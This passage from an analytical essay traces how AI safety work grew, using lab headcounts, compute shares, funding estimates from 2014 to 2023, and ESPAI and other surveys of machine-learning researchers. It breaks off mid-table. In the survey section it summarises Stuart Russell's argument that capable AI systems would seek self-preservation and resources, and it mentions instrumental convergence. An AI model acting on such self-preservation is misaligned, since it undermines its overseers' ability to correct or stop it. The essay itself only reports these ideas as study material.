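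When the companies declined to give Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson better figures, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff doing safety work. The Mint version of her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), reports that the firm found 373 such people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

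Anthropic accounted for 119 of them, three times McAleese's figure. Glass.ai counted more broadly, so the difference doesn't show that the number tripled within a few months. Its count covered people who keep systems secure or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, as well as those who align AI with human values. It also included temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low. Anthropic said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. None of the three companies offered an alternative figure.

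Measuring computing power avoids the difficulty with job titles, because a company can record what each experiment was for. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how computing power is allocated, as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. The Indian Express article *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* gives the result for a sample week in July. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, as did 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

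One week of data cannot show growth, but the same measure repeated over several years would be a good record of effort inside a company. The rules for sorting experiments would have to stay the same, and someone would also need to report total computing power. If that total doubles while safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, safety research still gets a third more computing power than before.

Safety spending would be another measure, but AI companies rarely publish it. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) found no figure for it in the company's draft prospectus, although about 80 of the 261 pages covered risks. The prospectus described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as uncertain.

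Pledges are a poor substitute for figures on actual spending. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligent systems and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both of its leaders had left. A series based on announcements would show a large rise in safety effort at OpenAI in 2023, however much of that computing power the team received.

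### Spending from 2014 to 2017

For the early years, Farquhar's spending estimates are better evidence than any back-cast, because he made them in February 2017, when the events were recent and he could ask the people involved. He put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. By these figures, spending grew by 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016, and he expected it to grow by 60% in 2017.

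The budgets for individual organisations add up as follows, in millions of dollars. FLI is the Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's 2015 gift.

| Where the money went | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| FHI and its strategy centre | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Smaller FLI grants | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
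| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

The growth in 2015 came mainly from MIRI and from the first safety researchers at companies, each adding about $0.7 million. In 2016 the smaller FLI grants supplied more than half of the increase. Spending was therefore already rising before *Concrete Problems* appeared. The series has no figures from before 2014, so it cannot show whether the rise began in 2015 or earlier, and a field that had doubled every year since 2010 would look the same in this table.

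Farquhar included only projects that described themselves as focused on AI safety or that people in the field pointed out to him, and he left out near-term AI policy. For an organisation that worked partly on safety, he used its mix of projects to estimate what fraction of its budget went to safety. He tried to date spending by when the work took place rather than when a donor announced the grant.

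Several of the numbers are uncertain. Farquhar estimated company spending by asking researchers inside and outside the companies how much time particular people spent on safety, then multiplying by a rough $300,000 per researcher to cover salary, overheads and computing. At that rate, the $1.6 million for 2016 would pay for about five researchers for the whole year. DeepMind accounts for $1 million of it, enough for more than three, but most of its safety researchers arrived at the end of the year, so some of this money probably belongs in 2017. The 2015 figure includes $150,000 for OpenAI, which its founders announced only that December.

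He calls the figures for 2017 "a very loose guess", and he had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire. The breakdown for 2017 also includes $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and hardly appears in the figures for 2015 and 2016, even though it spent $920,000 in 2015. If the forecast total includes that $1 million, about a quarter of the predicted rise comes from adding an organisation to the data, not from new activity.

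Re-granting can also make a total too high. Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for FHI's strategy centre through the Future of Life Institute, so an analyst could count the same money under the donor, the intermediary and the recipient. Farquhar listed the money only under FHI, but he admits that he may not have removed every duplicate.

### The lag between a grant and the research

The Future of Life Institute awarded its grants in 2015, but universities take months to process money and longer to hire people. Farquhar assumed that grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. He took these percentages from data on the grants as a whole, so they will be wrong for many projects.

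On this schedule, a $100,000 grant from 2015 pays for $37,000 of research in 2016 and $31,000 in 2017. On average, the money pays for work done about two years after the award. If a paper then takes up to a year to reach a conference, much of the work the grants funded would not appear in conference counts until 2017 or 2018.

The yearly totals depend heavily on whether grants are counted when they are awarded or when they are spent. The smaller grants account for about $1.9 million of spending in 2016. If that was 37% of their total value, they were worth about $5 million. Counting them by award date would add about $5 million to 2015 and remove their spending from 2016 and 2017.

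| Method of dating | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By spending | $1.75m | $3.3m | $6.6m | $10.5m |
| By award | $1.75m | $8.3m | $4.7m | $8.9m |

Funding rose almost fivefold in 2015 and fell by more than 40% in 2016 when counted in the year it was awarded. It roughly doubled in both years when counted in the year it was spent. The big rise in money therefore came a year before *Concrete Problems* if dated by award, but a large part of it came in the same year as the paper if dated by spending.

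The award date shows when a funder decided to support safety research, so it is the right date for testing whether donors moved before researchers published agendas. The spending date shows when the research took place. To test whether money led to research effort, an analyst should compare the award date with a separate measure of research, such as new staff or papers. Spending is a bad measure for this test because its timing is assumed from the award date, so assuming a one-year lag guarantees the result that effort follows money by a year.

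Farquhar claims that the FLI grants triggered the growth of smaller technical projects in 2016. The grants clearly paid for that growth, but some of the professors who received them might have done similar research with other money, and Farquhar's budget figures can't show whether they would have.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million to last five years. Counting the grant in the year it was awarded adds $11 million to 2021, while spreading it evenly adds $2.2 million to each of the five years. Open Philanthropy makes many multi-year grants, so its yearly award totals vary much more than the activity the grants fund.

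### How higher salaries inflate spending

Spending can also grow when researchers change employers. Farquhar mentions that several important researchers moved from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI. In his estimates, a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit post to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much. If the cost at a company is $300,000, the cost before the move would be about $30,000, so the move would add about $270,000 to total spending without adding anyone to the field.

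Company spending rose by $0.9 million in 2016, enough to pay for three more researchers at $300,000 each. If all three had come from posts that cost $30,000, about $0.8 million of that year's increase would have gone to higher salaries rather than additional researchers. Even in this extreme case, higher salaries would explain only a quarter of the year's total increase of $3.28 million. Excluding the companies, spending still nearly doubled, from $2.6 million in 2015 to $5.0 million in 2016.

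The tenfold difference is probably unusual too. MIRI spent $1.75 million in 2016 and ended the year with seven research fellows, which is $250,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the institute. When a researcher leaves MIRI for a company, MIRI's budget normally doesn't fall, because the institute keeps its office and hires someone else. If the budget did fall accordingly, the move would make little difference to total spending. Farquhar also points out that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind, in which case the higher cost would reflect a real increase in useful work, but nobody has a good way to check this.

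Pay has a larger effect over longer periods. An estimate for 2023 put the cost of safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up, at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure was calculated by multiplying the likely size of each safety team by the typical salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The midpoints for the four teams add up to 60 people, at an average cost of about $530,000 each. Compared with Farquhar's figures for 2016, company spending had grown 20-fold and the number of researchers about 11-fold. Most of the rest of the increase came from a higher cost per head.

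### Spending since 2017

Later estimates use different methods, so they give only a rough picture. Donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on the reduction of AI risk at $10 million to $50 million, which is consistent with either a sharp fall or modest growth.

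The largest amounts for 2023 were about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and the $32 million at companies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) added a programme worth about $10 million a year. Together these come to roughly $120 million, or a little less after subtracting what Open Philanthropy gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. That total is about 11 times Farquhar's forecast for 2017, equivalent to growth of 50% a year.

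This comparison probably overstates the growth in research. Much of the philanthropic money for 2023 is counted in the year it was awarded, while Farquhar tried to count money in the year it was spent, and higher pay accounts for part of the rise at companies. On the other hand, the 2023 total leaves out most individual donors and most government-funded academic research. Spending on AI safety almost certainly grew several times over between 2017 and 2023, but the figures are too uneven to locate a take-off within that period.

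The staff data for 2026 show that the definition can change a total even more. If each of the 373 people Glass.ai found cost $600,000 a year, the figure the 2023 estimate used for OpenAI and Anthropic, the four companies would be spending about $220 million on safety staff, seven times the company estimate for 2023. Some of the increase must be real, since the companies grew quickly, but Glass.ai also used a much broader definition.

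### When the funders arrived

The main funders entered at different times, and the early ones had begun before *Concrete Problems*.

| Funder | First substantial support for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, through the Future of Life Institute | Gift in January 2015, grants later that year |
| Open Philanthropy | 2015, as a co-funder of FHI's strategy centre |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly Jaan Tallinn's money | 2019 |
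| Donors of cryptocurrency | 2021, including $15.6 million and $4 million to MIRI |
| FTX Future Fund | February 2022 |
| British government | April 2023, £100 million for a taskforce on AI models |
| US National Science Foundation | 2023, $20 million over two years |
| OpenAI, and a group of AI companies | Late 2023, $10 million each |

Funders' dates need the same care as those of research groups. McAleese's list of non-technical organisations dates Open Philanthropy to 2017, but its money was already reaching FHI in 2015 and it sponsored a safety workshop in 2016. Using the founding date would wrongly place its entry after *Concrete Problems*. MIRI and FHI also had donors long before Musk, which is how they could spend $1.75 million in 2014. The table therefore shows when large new funders arrived, not when the first money did.

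A new programme can also depend on money from an existing funder. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the NSF programme's $20 million and about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. Counting each as an independent funder would exaggerate how widely interest in safety had spread among funders. The FTX Future Fund had promised about $32 million by August 2022, but after its collapse some recipients may never have received their full grants.

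The 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute are evidence against the idea that donors were waiting for *Concrete Problems* to provide workable research problems. A year before that paper, the institute found more than 30 projects to support, including faster verification of systems that control physical machines, methods for predicting when a deep network will be wrong, and ways to detect unusual inputs. Computer scientists already knew how to work on such problems. The grants still fit a broader version of the tractability account, since the institute had published its research priorities before awarding them.

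After *Concrete Problems* came out, Farquhar saw a shortage of principal investigators, the senior academics who run research groups, to pursue its agenda and others. He also observed that funding for non-technical work had fallen behind, probably because, he thought, such work is harder to specify and so harder to build a path into. He doesn't test this explanation, and technical research may also have attracted more money because companies wanted to hire the people who did it.

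By 2023 funders were specifying the problems they wanted studied. OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on interpretability, scalable oversight, and weak-to-strong generalisation, which concerns how a weaker supervisor can train a more capable model. *Concrete Problems* had included scalable oversight among its five topics seven years earlier, so in this case the research agenda came before the funding. In its programme, the NSF asked for ways to monitor systems for "unknown unknowns" and to examine the internal logic of trained models.

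In 2026, grantmakers describe a different shortage, of people to assess grants. Between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) report that promising opportunities go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. The staff had an interest in saying so, since they were trying to recruit more grantmakers at the time. Organisations that hire researchers similarly say they can find plenty of beginners but few people experienced enough to supervise them. Neither group gives a lack of research problems as the main obstacle.

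## Surveying machine-learning researchers

Most machine-learning researchers never work on AI safety, so surveys are the best way to measure their attention to it. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2022 and 2023. The rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but dating it more precisely depends on a 2019 survey that used different wording.

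### One question in three surveys

The best series comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with academic partners in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the other two. Each time, the survey team emailed people who had recently published at leading AI venues and offered to pay them to take part. To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions, so each question had far fewer respondents than the survey as a whole.

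| Survey | Open | Authors invited | Responses | Response rate | Answered the priority question | Want higher priority | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May–28 June | NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | 21% | 167 | 49% | ±7.6 |
| 2022 | 12 June–3 August | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 | 17% | 263 | 68% | ±5.6 |
| 2023 | 5–24 October | Six venues, 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,329 | 70% | ±2.5 |

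The 2016 survey closed a week after *Concrete Problems* appeared, so few respondents can have read it before answering. But they had lived through the publicity of 2014 and 2015.

For the priority question in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents chose one of five answers, from "much less" to "much more", to say how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The survey defined this as AI-related research that aims primarily to minimise the potential risks of AI systems, rather than to make them more capable. Its four examples were making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety; studying long-term existential risks; formal verification specific to AI; and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Almost all the questions stayed the same in the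 later surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

This definition falls between the narrow and broad senses of AI safety. It mentions existential risk, but a respondent who cared only about verification could also answer "much more". In 2023 the researchers tested whether the examples affected the answers by showing half the respondents a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two halves' average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Perhaps many respondents already thought of AI safety broadly enough to include bias.

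### How much the answer changed

A sample of 167 people gives only a rough idea of what all the authors thought. If a share *p* of *N* randomly chosen people give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *N*)

The 95% margin of error for the 2016 share is 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 167), or 7.6 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For 2016 and 2022 that is √(7.6² + 5.6²), or about 9 points. The share rose by about 20 points between those surveys, so the true rise was probably between 10 and 30 points, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the increase. Between 2022 and 2023 the share rose by 2 points with a margin of about 6, so support may have fallen slightly or risen by as much as 8 points.

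The published figures vary slightly. Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper gives the 2016 share as 48% in the text, but the answers in its table add up to 47%. Later publications give 49%. With 167 respondents, the gap between 47% and 49% is about three people. For 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives 69% instead of 68%, a gap that one respondent could explain.

The detailed answers show that support also became stronger. Between 2016 and 2022, the share answering "much more" rose from 14% to 33%, while "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. The share answering "more" stayed at 35%, and the share who wanted less priority for safety hardly changed, going from 13% to 11%.

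Growing fear of catastrophe is a poor explanation for the rise in support for safety research. In all three surveys, respondents estimated how likely various long-run outcomes would be if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% every time. The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 but was back at 9% in 2023, when support for safety research was still about 20 percentage points above its 2016 level. Many researchers evidently wanted more safety research without sharing the public's alarm, since more than half of respondents in both 2022 and 2023 thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

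### The 2019 survey

The ESPAI surveys leave a six-year gap in which the rise could have happened. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) can help narrow it. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019 and covered researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, along with some people who had taken the 2016 survey. Of the 3,030 people emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey, and 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority.

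This is the same share as in 2022. At face value, the whole rise had happened by October 2019, before GPT-3 came out in 2020 and more than three years before ChatGPT, so neither could have contributed to it. OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, an earlier text generator, in stages during 2019, but large language models were not yet famous.

However, Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety differently from ESPAI. They described it as "making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving" as their operators intend, and asked how much it should be prioritised relative to today. Hardly anyone would object to robust, trustworthy AI. The ESPAI definition also specifies research whose main aim is not to improve capabilities, whereas making a system more robust or obedient usually makes it more useful too. A respondent in 2019 could therefore support safety without giving up anything else.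 Zhang and colleagues warn that the different definitions may explain the apparent rise in support since 2016.

Other answers to their survey suggest that respondents had the broad sense in mind. About 15% said they were "very familiar" with AI safety, which the survey explained as having worked on the topic, yet only 0.3% of papers at three leading conferences that year dealt with AI safety in the narrow sense. Safety researchers may have been more likely than others to reply, but that could hardly explain a fiftyfold difference. When Zhang and colleagues asked which problems companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years, respondents rated five highest: bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance.

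Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results of these surveys. In 2023, ESPAI respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but those asked a similar question about every occupation put the date at 2116. AI Impacts also points out that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the forecasting half of the 2019 survey, found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The lower figure could reflect a temporary change in opinion or differences in the questions.

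The effect of the new definition on the 68% figure is unknown. If it added 10 points, the figure comparable with 2016 would be 58%, and about half the rise would have come before late 2019. If none of the rise had come by then, the definition must have added the full 19-point difference from 2016. Some movement before GPT-3 therefore seems likely, but the 2019 survey is not enough to establish it. The evidence that opinion moved before ChatGPT is much firmer, because it comes from two surveys that used the same question, the second of which closed in August 2022. A new survey could measure the effect of the wording by giving each definition to a random half of its respondents, which would make the 2019 figure usable.

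### A question with a moving baseline

The ESPAI question is about priority relative to the current level, so a researcher's answer can change even if their view of the right level stays the same. Suppose a researcher thinks 3% of papers at leading conferences should be about safety. They would have answered "much more" in 2019, when the share was 0.3%, and "less" in 2024, when it was 4.2%.

Conversely, if safety research grows and the share of people who want more of it stays the same, some of them must have raised the level they consider right. This could have happened between 2022 and 2023, when safety's share of conference papers rose from 1.0% to 1.5%. By October 2023 the British government was also preparing its summit. Support may therefore have grown despite the flat result. Likewise, researchers' views may have changed more between 2016 and 2022 than the rise of about 20 points suggests,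 because the number of safety researchers and their funding also grew.

This reasoning assumes that respondents judge priority by the amount or share of safety research. They may instead compare safety research with the amount of work on making AI more powerful, or with how dangerous current systems seem. If investment in capabilities grew faster than safety research in 2023, a researcher with unchanged views might think that society was giving safety a lower priority than before and answer "more" for the first time. Support could then have fallen even though the survey result stayed flat. Many respondents probably also had only a vague idea of how much safety research existed.

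The question would be easier to interpret if it asked for levels, such as what percentage of AI research should be about safety and what percentage respondents think already is. Without both numbers, the series shows how many researchers are dissatisfied with the current priority, which only partly measures how much safety research they want.

### Whether researchers saw a problem they could work on

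No ESPAI question directly measures whether researchers saw a way to work on AI safety, as the tractability account requires, but three come close. They concern an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2015 research priorities.

Respondents read Russell's summary of the argument for concern about AI. Russell writes that the main worry is an AI system's ability to make high-quality decisions, whether or not it is conscious. Its goals may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. Any sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep existing and to gain resources, because both help it carry out its task. Finally, a system that optimises for only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extremes, including things people care about. Russell compares this to the genie in the lamp, who grants exactly what you ask for instead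 of what you want.

The surveys asked whether an argument about misaligned AI pointed to an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem was compared with those others. These questions concern AI safety in the narrow sense, so the answers are a better guide to concern about misaligned AI than answers to the priority question.

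| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important problems in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | – |
| As valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% | – |
| Less or much less valuable | 63% | 40% | – |
| Harder or much harder | 33% | 57% | 57% |

For 2023, Grace and colleagues say only that respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem than on others.

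In 2016 about 70% of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. AI Impacts described the results as "broad support" for the arguments about AI safety, and stressed that a third of respondents thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. The figures also show that most researchers who took the problem seriously saw better uses for their time. Scott Aaronson stayed away from the field for years for a similar reason.

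By 2022 the share who thought the problem more valuable to work on had more than tripled, but it was still only 27%, less than half the share who called the problem very important. If about as many people answered this question as answered the priority question, the margin of error on the rise is about 7 points, so the change is real. The rise fits the tractability account, but a simpler explanation is that people who come to think a problem more important will usually think work on it more valuable, even if they see no better way to approach it.

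One way to separate the two explanations is to score each set of answers from 1 to 5 and compare the averages. Between 2016 and 2022, the average rose from 3.0 to 3.6 for importance and from 2.2 to 2.9 for value. If researchers had also come to think the problem was more tractable, value should have risen clearly more than importance. Before rounding, the increases were 0.6 for value and 0.5 for importance, which are too close to tell apart with samples of this size.

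The average for difficulty also rose, from 3.1 to 3.6. This need not contradict the tractability account, even though its supporters would expect the problem to look easier. A hard problem can still offer plenty of useful work, and people often discover how hard a problem is only when they start on it. Curing cancer is hard, for example, but a young biologist can still find an experiment to run. A better test would be to ask researchers whether they could name a project on the problem that they could start with their present skills.

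The timing of the surveys also does little to identify a cause. Almost all the 2016 answers came before *Concrete Problems*, while the 2022 answers came after that paper, several other agendas and GPT-3, any of which could have made the work seem more valuable. The 2019 survey's findings on safety do not include Russell's argument, so they cannot narrow the gap between 2016 and 2022.

### What newer surveys ask instead

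O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the ESPAI surveys for treating researchers as forecasters. They argue that asking for the probability of human extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

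The question allowed only one main worry, so the 97% of researchers outside the 3.4% figure may include some who were concerned about existential risk but worried more about something else, such as misinformation. AI safety in the narrow sense was also split across several categories. Alignment and control had 4.0%, and there were smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, explains the team's method in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story".

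The two surveys' findings differ less than their headlines suggest. Researchers in both ranked misuse of AI by people among their top worries. In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios they were given, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Many of the same ESPAI researchers, when asked, also gave extinction a probability of 5% or 10% and wanted more safety research.

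Although the paper is from 2026, its data come from June and July 2024, so they don't capture how researchers responded to the events of the following two years. There is also no earlier edition for comparison, and the sample differs from those of the ESPAI surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had written preprints in four areas of computer science, including people in other fields who apply AI or study its effects on society. The difference between their 3% and the ESPAI's earlier 70% therefore does not show that concern collapsed.

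A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked researchers what they knew about AI safety as well as what they thought of it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at research, was too far away to be worth worrying about.

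Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. When Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. For scalable oversight the figure was 58%, although *Concrete Problems* had included it among its five topics nine years earlier. Familiarity was probably even lower among machine-learning researchers outside safety, because about 9% of Field's respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. A research agenda can apparently become a standard reference within its field while most people outside the field know little about the problems it covers.

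Field found that the respondents least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Learning about AI safety might make people more concerned, or concerned people might read more about it. Field's report also describes interviews that Vael Gates held with about 100 AI researchers in 2022. The researchers preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. This suggests that papers like *Concrete Problems* suited their audience, but it does not show that such papers changed anyone's research.

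Other surveys measure attention differently. In a 2022 survey, 36% of researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. Both results are informative about their own year, but neither can extend the ESPAI series because their questions differ too much from ESPAI's.

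### Who answered, and who joined the field

Between 79% and 85% of the people invited to each of the three ESPAI surveys did not take part. If researchers who already cared about AI risk were more likely to answer, all three surveys would overstate support for safety research. A constant bias would matter less for dating a rise in support, because it would raise every figure by roughly the same amount, but a growing bias could create a false rise.

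Response bias could have grown between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. By 2023 the earlier surveys were well known, and the invitations linked to them and named some of the researchers and their institutions. A recipient who followed the links would have learned that the survey asked about extinction. Open Philanthropy helped pay for both surveys, which might also have put off some sceptics who looked into it.

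Enthusiasts do not seem to have become much more likely to take part between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Both surveys asked how much thought people had given to when human-level AI might arrive, and the share who answered "a great deal" was 8% in 2016 and 7.6% in 2023. If many more enthusiasts had been taking part, this share should have risen, especially since the subject was attracting more attention from everyone.

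The 2016 and 2023 surveys were both biased towards junior researchers. In 2016, respondents had worked in the field for 8.6 years on average, against 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents, and had about 2,700 citations against 4,500. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, though they are unlikely to be due to chance. In 2023, authors with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, as were people who worked in industry. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, but it may still have affected their views on safety research.

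Another concern is that dropouts may have inflated the 2022 figure. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey that year, compared with 95% in 2023. The questions on safety research came near the end in 2016, and if the order was similar in 2022, people who found the subject tedious may have left before reaching them. But the 2023 survey had few dropouts and found almost the same level of support, so dropouts probably did not account for much of the rise.

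The populations changed more than the response rates did. The 2016 survey contacted 1,634 NeurIPS and ICML authors, while the 2022 survey invited about 4,300, roughly half of those eligible from the same two conferences. The pool had grown about fivefold, so most people in it in 2022 could not have been in the 2016 pool. Support might have risen because newcomers were more sympathetic to AI safety, even if nobody already in the field changed their mind. This makes no difference to measuring attention, but it matters for explaining the rise, because publicity or a research agenda might persuade established researchers or might influence which students enter the field.

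Surveying the same people again would help separate these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues included some 2016 respondents in their survey, and in 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey to compare their answers over time. Comparing only the people who answered the same priority question in 2016 and 2022 would show how much established researchers had changed their views, but the sample would be small because only 167 people answered that question in 2016.

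The 2023 survey changed the population again by adding authors from ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues found that people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the sample, held very similar opinions to the whole group. Their detailed comparison mostly covers forecasts, such as when AI will be able to fold laundry, rather than views on safety research, but nothing in it suggests that adding the new venues masked a large change in opinion between 2022 and 2023.

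### No baseline before 2016

The surveys begin too late to show how researchers responded to *Superintelligence* or the open letter of January 2015. The 49% recorded in 2016 could have followed a steep rise over the previous two years, or the figure could have been about the same for a decade. If there was a steep rise, researchers' attention took off before the first ESPAI survey, and the later rise of about 20 points was a second stage.

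Researchers had surveyed AI experts in 2009, 2011 and 2012–13, but mainly about the future of AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, how soon superintelligence would follow, and what risks the experts saw. The survey predates *Superintelligence*, so its timing is ideal for a baseline. But the questions on risk concerned how AI would turn out, and the answers cannot show how many experts wanted more safety research. ESPAI also used a more demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence, which weakens comparisons even where the questions overlap.

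The remaining evidence for the years before 2016 is mostly people's memories and impressions. When AI Impacts presented the 2016 results, it mentioned a recent perception that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among AI researchers, but said it was hard to tell whether this came from a loud minority. David Krueger's memories of conferences around that time fit this perception. Both suggest that attitudes changed before the first survey, but we can't use them to measure the change or identify the year it began.

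## Putting the series on one calendar

A newspaper reports an event within days, but a conference paper appears a year or more after its authors started work on it. Comparing the raw dates would therefore make press attention seem to come before research effort, even if journalists and researchers had acted on the same day. To correct this, an analyst moves each series back by its lag, so that it shows when people decided to act.

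### Moving each series back by its lag

Lags vary, so the corrected date must be a range. If a series rises between dates *a* and *b*, and the lag is *m* to *n* months, the decisions fell between *a* − *n* and *b* − *m*. For example, researchers submitted the 2024 conference papers between autumn 2023 and May 2024. If a project takes three to twelve months from decision to submission, they chose these projects between autumn 2022 and February 2024.

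| Series | Date in the data | Lag to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage and public letters | Publication | Days or weeks |
| Surveys | Weeks when the survey was open | None, but the opinions may be years old |
| Workshops | Day of the event | 4 to 8 months |
| Preprints | Day of submission | 3 to 12 months |
| Conference papers | Conference | 9 to 19 months, or more after a rejection |
| Spending | Year of the work | Up to a year for salaries, about two years for university grants |
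| Headcounts | Year of hiring | Up to a year |

The times for research and hiring are rough assumptions. The others come from conference deadlines and grant schedules.

An analyst testing whether attention prompted a research agenda should use the date its authors began work, but one testing whether the agenda prompted effort by other people should use the date those people could first read it. MIRI was following a technical agenda during 2014 but did not publish it until that December, so using December for both tests would overstate how long attention preceded the agenda.

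### The two periods

Preprint dates need less correction than conference paper dates. AI preprints often appear months or years before the peer-reviewed version (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*). *A genealogy of AI safety* searched arXiv, the main preprint server, for a list of safety phrases and counted each matching paper once, by submission date. The yearly total doubled in 2023 and grew about two and a half times in 2024.

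The next table applies the lags to the first period. Readers can compare it with three fixed publication dates: *Superintelligence* (July 2014), MIRI's agenda (December 2014) and *Concrete Problems* (June 2016).

| Series, 2014–2017 | What the data show | Likely date of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Press worry about losing control of AI | A rise at some point from 2009 to 2015 | 2009–2015 |
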